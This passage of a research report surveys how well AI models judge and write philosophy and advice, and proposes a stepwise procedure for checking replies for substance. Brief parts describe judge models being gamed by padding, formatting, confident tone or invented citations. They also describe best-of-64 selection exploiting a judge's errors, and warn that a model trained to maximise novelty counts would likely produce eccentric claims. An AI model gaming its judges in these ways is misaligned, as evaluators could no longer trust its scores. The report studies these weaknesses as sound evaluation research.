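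The critique fails because the first premise only reports a belief. "Tom believes there are ghosts in the attic" contains the word "ghosts", but it can be true in a world without any. Similarly, someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes there is one. But that person can't accept both premises, so the moral claim must come from the second. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then Bertie ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

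The table compares the raters' average scores for the weak critique with Opus 4's.

| Quality | What it measures | Raters | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1.00 | 1.0 |
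| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 rated the critique clear, relevant and free of padding, as the raters did. Its only error was in judging whether the objection worked. In its written reasoning, it described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive", which is close to the right answer, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. Objecting to a hidden moral premise is a standard response to arguments of this kind, so the model may have credited the objection without checking that it applied.

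This was one of Opus 4's largest errors in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical of how models fail, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### How far the raters agreed

Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences and revised their ratings when someone raised a point they had missed.

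The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score and half on the other qualities. By this measure, people's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model, differed from the group's average by 0.17. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their ratings went into that average.

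Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. One that remained was about a critique of the claim that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth, and suggests that both are equally unfree to walk. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because raters differed in how intuitive they found the comparison.

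The raters were the dataset's creators and two people who helped them, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have agreed less. But in one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

### How the models ranked

The researchers compared models by checking whether each one ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did. Suppose she scored two critiques 0.9 and 0.2. A model's loss would be 0 for the right order, 0.7 for the wrong order and 0.35 for a tie. If her scores were 0.45 and 0.43, the loss for the wrong order would be only 0.02. A model's final loss is its average over 856 pairs, weighted so that each position counts equally.

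Random ratings lost 0.173. A random order loses half the gap between Cooper's scores on average, so the average gap must have been about 0.35. Dividing a model's loss by 0.35 gives its error rate, with larger gaps counting for more. The last column below gives the resulting estimate of how often each model chose the right order.

| Model | Version from | Loss | Right order (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
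| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.080 | 77% |
| o3-pro | 2025 | 0.083 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 0.090 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.115 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.146 | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.148 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0.158 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2025 | 0.173 | 50% |

Newer and larger models generally judged better. GPT-4.1 nano, which was recent but small, did no better than chance. The margins of error are about 0.02 either way, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but the gap between GPT-5 and the 2023 and 2024 models is too large to be noise.

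The models were less reliable at scoring a single critique than at choosing the better of two. On one common measure of error, only a few of the best models did better than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

Some of the models' success may also come from recognising style. Model-written critiques were more often weak, and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a model judge could raise its score by preferring the researchers' prose. The newest models in the ranking are from August 2025, and stronger ones released since may judge better.

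*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested a related skill, identifying the legal philosophy behind judges' opinions. It found that leading models did this about as consistently as annotators with legal training. But a reader can recognise a judge's philosophy without knowing whether the judge's argument for it is good.

### Writing philosophy

There is much less evidence about how well models produce arguments. One source is Cooper and colleagues' ratings of model-written critiques, which are mostly unfavorable. Occasionally a model made a correct point, but what it wrote next showed that it hadn't understood the point. However, the researchers chose many of these critiques because model judges disagreed about them or were fooled by them, so they aren't a fair sample of what models write.

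Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) obtained more favourable ratings in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* Each year from 2023 to 2025, a group of philosophy students and scholars wrote questions that they thought would distinguish people's answers from a model's. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a model answered them all. The group then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

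| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the model scored higher than the professors on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). It also led on philosophical depth, 4.1 to 3.7.

The study is too small to support firm conclusions. It began with 16 raters, many of them students, and no more than 14 remained by 2025. The researchers give no margins of error. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, which gives a professor little incentive to write careful answers.

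In interviews, the same group was far more critical of AI. One student described answering a model's defence of free will with a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that draws an absurd conclusion from an opponent's view. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The student called AI a master of "philosophy soup", which soothes the reader without examining the assumptions behind a question.

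Meng and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may not have measured what the group valued. The interviewees also knew they were discussing AI, which could have made them harsher. A single written answer doesn't show how its author handles an objection, so a model could earn high marks for its first answer and still fail the student's test.

Other expert reactions are anecdotal. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025) describes an experiment by the philosopher Jason Bridges, who had GPT-5 write a 1,000-word essay criticising T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. The post's answer to the question in its title is "A lot, it appears".

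The philosopher Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), recalled reviewing an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. He said that the submissions he suspects of being AI-written have faults that would get them rejected anyway. But a referee wouldn't suspect a good AI-written submission, so his experience can't show how many of those there are.

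In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer write that "nobody knows" how much AI improved at philosophical tasks over the past year. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review of language models in research by Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, still relies on the GPT-3 experiment when it discusses philosophy.

Better evidence may come from the first AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries on 31 October 2026. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI and explained how they produced them. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other prominent philosophers, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The winning essays will show what models can do with skilled human guidance, but not how good a typical model-written essay is.

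### What a proof checker adds

In mathematics, by contrast, models proved major open results in 2026, and computers checked the proofs. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) lists the resolution of longstanding conjectures among the achievements of models and the agents built on them. A new proof has substance because it is clear, open to challenge and adds to what people knew. So the shallowness of models' philosophy doesn't show that they are generally unable to produce substance.

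One explanation for the difference is that mathematics has a reliable check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Developers can use it in training to reward only proofs that pass, and researchers can use it afterwards to discard failed attempts. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify.

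A fallible judge helps much less. Suppose that one philosophical argument in 100 is good, and that a judge accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, the judge accepts 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so only one in 12 accepted arguments is good. Generating more arguments would produce more good ones, but the share of accepted arguments that are good would stay the same.

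A solution to an open problem in mathematics is also guaranteed to be new, whereas a sound philosophical argument can repeat what everyone in the field has already read. Models' essays tend to make the same arguments as one another, and even a perfect check on validity would not correct that.

Results on the Law School Admission Test give the explanation some support. Test takers must find assumptions and flaws in short arguments written in ordinary language, and the test has an answer key. GPT-4 scored 163 out of 180, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a model has reached 180. Models can evaluate verbal arguments very well when each question has one defensible answer. But the passages are short and the answers are multiple choice, so the test may simply be easier than philosophy.

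Cooper and colleagues also found that turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, made little difference to how well it judged critiques. Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, and the researchers' best guess is that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual problems.

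That guess may be too strong. Every model received a prompt to think step by step, so even models without the special mode could write out their reasoning. The top two models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are reasoning models. Their training may have helped, or they may have been better for other reasons.

The Aunt Dahlia argument also complicates the explanation. Opus 4 got it wrong, even though a careful reader can check it in a few minutes and the raters agreed almost perfectly. There was a right answer, but the model didn't apply the test that would have revealed it.

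Poor evaluation can also make a capable model look weak. When *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* corrected faulty questions and grading in a set of physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent. Philosophy has no answer key to correct, so raters may have marked some good answers as mistakes and given some weak ones high marks.

The philosopher Dan Kaufman doubts that philosophy could have such a check. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), he argues that philosophy's central disputes have lasted for millennia and will never produce a "pile of truths". He adds that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose human feelings that software lacks.

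One reader replied that philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms, and that questions tend to stop counting as philosophy once someone answers them. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophers accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why, even when they can't agree on which theory is true. The agreement among Cooper and colleagues' raters supports Jimenez-Cordero's reply. A model may need feelings to understand grief, but it doesn't need them to see that reporting a belief is different from endorsing it.

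Expert review gives philosophy a partial check. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) describes publication in a leading journal as "evidence about evidence", because readers can infer from it that several experts found the reasoning worth taking seriously. But this review is slow. Cooper and colleagues needed a full working day of meetings to settle their ratings of 52 critiques, while a training run may need many thousands of judgements.

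If models' performance depends on having a reliable way to check answers, they should do better in logic and other formal areas of philosophy than in ethics or aesthetics. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) suggests the same and notes that the competition's judges lean towards technical fields. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction directly. Cooper and colleagues labelled some of their critiques by topic, so comparing models' errors on decision theory with their errors on ethics would be an easy first step.

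## How to evaluate advice and philosophy for substance

An evaluator can test a reply by examining it claim by claim. This takes longer than asking how good the reply seems, but the evaluator is less likely to be fooled. The note after each step below shows how well supported the step is. "Proposal" means that the step follows from the definition of substance but nobody appears to have tested it on advice.

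1. Remove the author's name and persona. (Established)
2. Split the reply into claims, restate each in plain words, and drop any that you can't restate. (Proposal)
3. Ask whether a sensible person could hold the opposite of each remaining claim. (Proposal)
4. Find out which claims the asker had already considered. (Proposal)
5. If the reply argues for something, list its premises and see whether it answers the strongest objection. (Partly tested, on philosophy)
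6. See whether readers can tell which asker the advice belongs to. (Proposal)

A claim can get through all six steps and still be false, so the evaluator also has to check the facts.

### Hiding the author and restating the claims

People rate the same empty statement as more credible when it is attributed to a physicist, which is the main reason to hide the author from raters. Cooper and colleagues first showed raters the sources of the philosophical critiques, then hid them because they could bias the ratings. Raters could still often tell when a model had written a critique. An evaluator can allow for this by asking raters to guess the author and checking whether the guesses predict the scores.

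The restatement step tests for Cohen's "unclarifiable unclarity". A generous reader may supply a meaning that the text lacks, so two people should restate each sentence separately. If their versions make different claims, the sentence doesn't make a clear claim.

Using a model to restate advice is risky. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, researchers asked the OLMo 3 assistant to rewrite more than 15,000 pieces of advice in a different style while keeping the verdict, stance and depth. Only 36.5 percent of the replies kept their advisory stance, and 38 percent of the challenging ones became reassuring. The typical reply grew from 51 words to 116. OLMo 3 is a small model and a larger one may do better, but a person should still compare each restatement with the original.

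### Opposites and novelty

Asking whether a sensible person could believe the opposite is stricter than Cohen's negation test. "Money isn't everything" passes Cohen's test but fails the stricter one, because hardly anyone would argue that money is everything.

Only the person asking can judge whether advice is new to them, and existing rating forms tend to leave this out. The form in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* has five items, which cover tone, understanding of the situation, honesty, potential harm and unnecessary length. The item on understanding contrasts attention to the specific facts with "generic advice", so it covers whether the advice fits the situation. No item covers whether the person already knew what the reply told them.

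### Premises and objections

A critique can be correct about a claim that hardly matters to the argument, or dispute a central claim without refuting it. Cooper and colleagues therefore had raters score how central the disputed claims are and how strongly the critique refutes them.

One text in their dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and claims that it frees voters from having to think strategically. A critique points out that voters still have to do so. Suppose Alice likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, she should vote only for A, because a vote for B might help B beat A.

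One rater gave this critique 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave it 0.50 and 0.55. Multiplying centrality by strength gives similar results, 0.32 and 0.28, and the raters' overall scores were also close, at 0.35 and 0.27. Cooper and colleagues recommend using only the product, because raters divide the same judgement differently between the two scores.

A proposed use of the same multiplication is to find the strongest objection to a piece of advice. An evaluator could score each objection by multiplying how much the recommendation depends on the challenged premise by how badly the objection damages that premise. The objection with the highest score is the strongest.

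### The three answers to the nurse

Suppose the nurse tells the evaluator that she has listed the pros and cons, compared the two salaries and talked to her sister. Her sister told her to trust herself, put her health first and see either job as a chance to grow.

In the pseudo-profound answer, "The path you seek is already walking within you" can be generously paraphrased as "You already know what you want." A sensible person could deny that, but it isn't new to the nurse, because her sister has already told her the same thing. The other two sentences, about the threshold and "the becoming of the work," can't be restated in plain words.

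The platitude answer makes eight clear claims. Four have a sensible opposite. For example, someone could reasonably tell a nurse with a Friday deadline to hurry, or tell an exhausted person to distrust her gut. The test for opposites therefore misses these four platitudes, but the question about novelty catches them because the nurse had already considered them.

The answer with the pay figures makes ten claims. Three follow directly from her message: any day job ends the night bonus, leaving the hospital means giving up the promotion, and the clinic means two more days a week. The other seven, including the $7,500 figure and the suggestion of a day post on her own ward, are new to her and open to dispute.

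That answer also contains an argument. It depends on the assumptions that another year of nights would hurt her more than the promotion would help, that a day post would end the nights and keep the promotion, and that her manager can say by Friday whether there will be a day post. The strongest objection is to the last assumption, because her manager may say "I'll see what I can do", and the answer only includes advice for a yes or a no.

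| Step | Standing | Pseudo-profound | Platitudes | Pay figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the author | Established | No name, but a sage's voice | Nothing to hide | Nothing to hide |
| Restate the claims | Proposal | 1 of 3 sentences survives | 8 of 8 claims survive | 10 of 10 claims survive |
| Sensible opposite | Proposal | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| New to the nurse | Proposal | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Argument | Partly tested | None | "Health first", but no conclusion | Complete, with one objection unanswered |
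| Swap test (expected) | Proposal | About 20% | About 20% | Well above 20% |

The counts depend on how the evaluator splits the sentences, which could explain a difference between six and seven but not one between none and seven. The last row is a prediction, since no readers have taken the test.

### The swap test

In the swap test, readers get five pieces of advice and the five messages that prompted them, and try to match each piece to its message. If the advice would suit all five askers equally well, readers can only guess, and they get 20 percent right on average. A score of 40 percent shows some fit, though not much, because readers could get it by recognising a quarter of the advice and guessing the rest (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/5).

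One reader's score is weak evidence, because a reader who guesses will score 40 percent or more about a quarter of the time. Of the 120 ways to match five pieces of advice to five askers, 31 get at least two right.

About 35 judgements are enough to distinguish 40 percent accuracy from the 20 percent expected by chance when readers choose among five askers. In the simplest design, each judgement comes from a new reader, who sees one piece of advice and chooses which asker it was meant for. The evaluator decides beforehand to count 12 or more correct answers as evidence of fit. Readers who are guessing reach 12 about 3 percent of the time, while readers who are right 40 percent of the time reach it in 80 percent of tests. With only ten judgements, readers who are guessing get four or more right 12 percent of the time.

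Seven readers who each match a full set of five replies also produce 35 matches. But a reader who gets one match in a set wrong must get at least one other wrong, and seven readers who are guessing will together get at least 12 right about 5 percent of the time. In either design, the advice should come from several sets of askers, or the result will apply only to those five replies.

The choice of askers matters as much as the number of readers. If the nurse's message is grouped with questions from a plumber and a violinist, readers can match each piece of advice to its asker by topic. A harder test would use her and four other night nurses, all with offers of day work. One has a manager who has already refused her a day post, another works on a ward that is about to close, a third has no prospect of promotion, and a fourth sleeps well and only wants more money. "Ask for a day post on your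 own ward" would be useless to at least the first two.

The evaluator should also delete facts that the advice repeats from the message. Otherwise, "You work nights and must answer by Friday" would get a perfect score even though it contains no advice.

### Length

Ratings can also reflect features that have little to do with substance. Length is the best studied, and current results for model judges conflict.

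In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When the judges preferred one summary consistently enough to give a verdict, the longer one won 74 percent of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When all summaries were held to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won 57 percent of the time. Some of the original preference for length may have been sensible, since a longer summary can include more.

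*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content by having a model expand answers without adding facts. The score below is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
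| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. They could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded filler.

Newer judges may have the opposite fault. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by having them compare answers of known quality. When the researchers padded the better answer with redundant sentences, all five judges turned against it often enough to count as biased. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed this bias, because marking down the padded answer would have been correct.

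*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot conversations, with every bias score below 0.011, but warns against applying this result to other tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge is biased toward longer or shorter replies. The safest course is to pad some of the actual replies, both good and bad, and count how many verdicts change.

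Limiting length helps, but asking for a word count isn't enough. Depending on the model, 7 to 60 percent of first drafts in the *Guardian* test came within 10 percent of the target length. Zarei and colleagues used a program to count the words and send each draft back with the figures, and all but 4 of the 800 summaries eventually met the limit. For advice, the limit also has to leave room for reasons. The answer with the pay figures is 111 words long, and cutting it to 48 words, the length of the platitudes, would remove most of what makes it useful.

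### Formatting, tone and order

Soumik found a larger bias towards formatting. Given the same content with and without headings, bullet points and similar markup, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for those four judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the bias in Claude from 0.68 to 0.49. Soumik recommends removing the markup before judging, which is simpler.

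A confident tone can also raise scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that models scored confident job-interview answers 3.276 on average and hedged ones 2.610. The size of this effect depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by at most 2 percentage points under one judging procedure and by 8 to 14 points under another.

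Judges are less swayed by a confident tone when they know the answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote wrong answers to factual questions in an assertive tone and correct ones in a hesitant tone. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99 percent of the time, and two smaller judges did so about 92 percent of the time. Fake citations misled the judges more often. When the wrong answer cited invented research, Claude was correct 78.8 percent of the time and Gemma 4, a small Google model, was correct 51 percent of the time.

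Warning the judges about false authority beforehand raised these figures to 90.6 and 74.8 percent. Asking them to review their own verdicts for bias helped less with citations, but it improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias that Yin and colleagues tested. All the comparisons had a correct answer. A judge has no correct answer to rely on when one reply tells the nurse to leave and another tells her to stay, so tone may influence verdicts on advice more.

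Emotional tone is a particular concern because advice is often emotional. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers to questions, many of them in mathematics and science, rewrote one answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and had judges compare the two. The tone swayed both the 2026 judges and typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the lower ratings.

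The order of the answers mattered little to the 2026 judges. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question would, compared with 37 and 21 more for two judges from 2024. Order can still matter when the answers are nearly the same. When Zarei and colleagues' judges, most of them from 2025, had to pick a winner between closely matched summaries, they contradicted themselves in 24 to 53 percent of cases after the order changed. Allowing them to answer "equal" and having them judge one criterion at a time reduced the contradictions by 44 to 65 percent. Two pieces of generic advice are also likely to be closely matched, so an evaluator should present them in both orders and allow ties.

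### A single overall score

An average can hide changes that matter. In Xiao and colleagues' test, expert personas raised scores for depth and lowered scores for clarity, and the overall score hardly changed. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, experienced advice-givers rated the repaired model 0.15 points higher than the original for honesty about risks and responsibilities, but also 0.21 points higher for potential harm. Combining those ratings would suggest that little had changed, but someone choosing a model for worried people would want to see both.

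For the same reason, the evaluator should report each count from the procedure separately. A reply with seven new claims and an unanswered objection needs a different correction from one with no new claims.

### Choosing the best of 64 replies

Developers often use a judge to choose among replies, which magnifies the judge's errors. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* measured this in 2026 using 256 situations. The OLMo 3 assistant wrote 64 replies to each situation, and a Gemma model picked the one it scored highest. A Qwen model then scored those picks.

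The researchers ran the test twice, once for advice quality on a seven-point scale and once for how closely the reply's stance matched that of a human reply to the same person. In the table, a stance score nearer zero means a closer match.

| Measure | Judge | One reply at random | Gemma's pick of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Gemma | 5.09 | 6.04 | 0.95 |
| Quality | Qwen | 5.05 | 5.58 | 0.53 |
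| Match with the human stance | Gemma | −1.74 | −0.94 | 0.80 |
| Match with the human stance | Qwen | −1.87 | −1.65 | 0.22 |

When Qwen was the judge, the measured gain in quality was 56 percent of the gain measured with Gemma as the judge, and the gain in matching the human stance was only 28 percent. When the two judges' roles were swapped, the figures were 63 and 20 percent.

Part of the gain probably disappears when Qwen judges the replies because each score combines a real difference between replies with the judge's own error. The highest of 64 scores tends to go to a reply that is better than most and also benefits from Gemma's errors, but Qwen makes different errors. If the real differences and the errors vary equally, about half the gain is real. The judges seem to have disagreed more about stance than about quality.

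Training on a judge's quality scores held up better than picking one reply from 64. Over 250 steps, Gemma's average score rose from 5.10 to 5.48 and Qwen's from 5.05 to 5.46, so Qwen's scores showed the whole gain. The judges agreed more about stance when they compared each reply directly with the human one (a correlation of 0.71) than when they scored the replies separately (0.36).

An evaluator who selects replies with one judge should therefore report scores from another, preferably from a different company. A sample of human ratings is still necessary, because two judges can both give high scores to the same platitudes, or both miss a harm that people notice, as these two did with the repaired model.

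### Objections to the procedure

Restating a poem or a ritual in plain words can destroy what it does. "Ashes to ashes" contains no claim that mourners could dispute, and a plain version would not comfort them. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use restatement to decide whether such words are worth saying. It is meant for text that someone offers as a reason to act or believe. If a guru's reply ends in "Leave", the evaluator can ask what supports that instruction and judge the imagery separately, for instance by asking the nurse whether it helped her think.

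A new philosophical idea may be hard to restate until readers have worked on it. An evaluator can mark a difficult passage "unresolved" and ask the author what would be different if it were false. The answer is less informative when a model wrote the passage, since a model can easily invent a meaning afterwards. In that case, the evaluator could ask the model to explain the passage in several separate conversations and check whether the explanations agree.

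Familiar advice may be what helps. If the nurse is falling asleep at the wheel, "don't drive home after a night shift" matters more than any new calculation about her pay, but it would score zero on the novelty step. The procedure measures what a reply adds to her knowledge, which is different from how useful the reply is. One remedy is to ask her whether she had considered each familiar claim and whether she was acting on it. The evaluator can then record any claim she knew but was ignoring as a reminder. Finding out whether the reminder helped requires a later follow-up, and a general well-being score may be too broad to show it.

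Rewarding novelty can also reward odd claims. "Turn down both jobs and train as a falconer" is clear and disputable, and the nurse has almost certainly not considered it. Checking for relevance excludes some of these claims, and the argument step excludes more, since the falconry reply gives no reason that accounts for how she would pay her rent. But an eccentric suggestion with a plausible reason could still outscore sound, ordinary advice. It is therefore safer to use the count of new claims to diagnose replies than to reward them, because a model trained to maximise that count would probably make many such suggestions.
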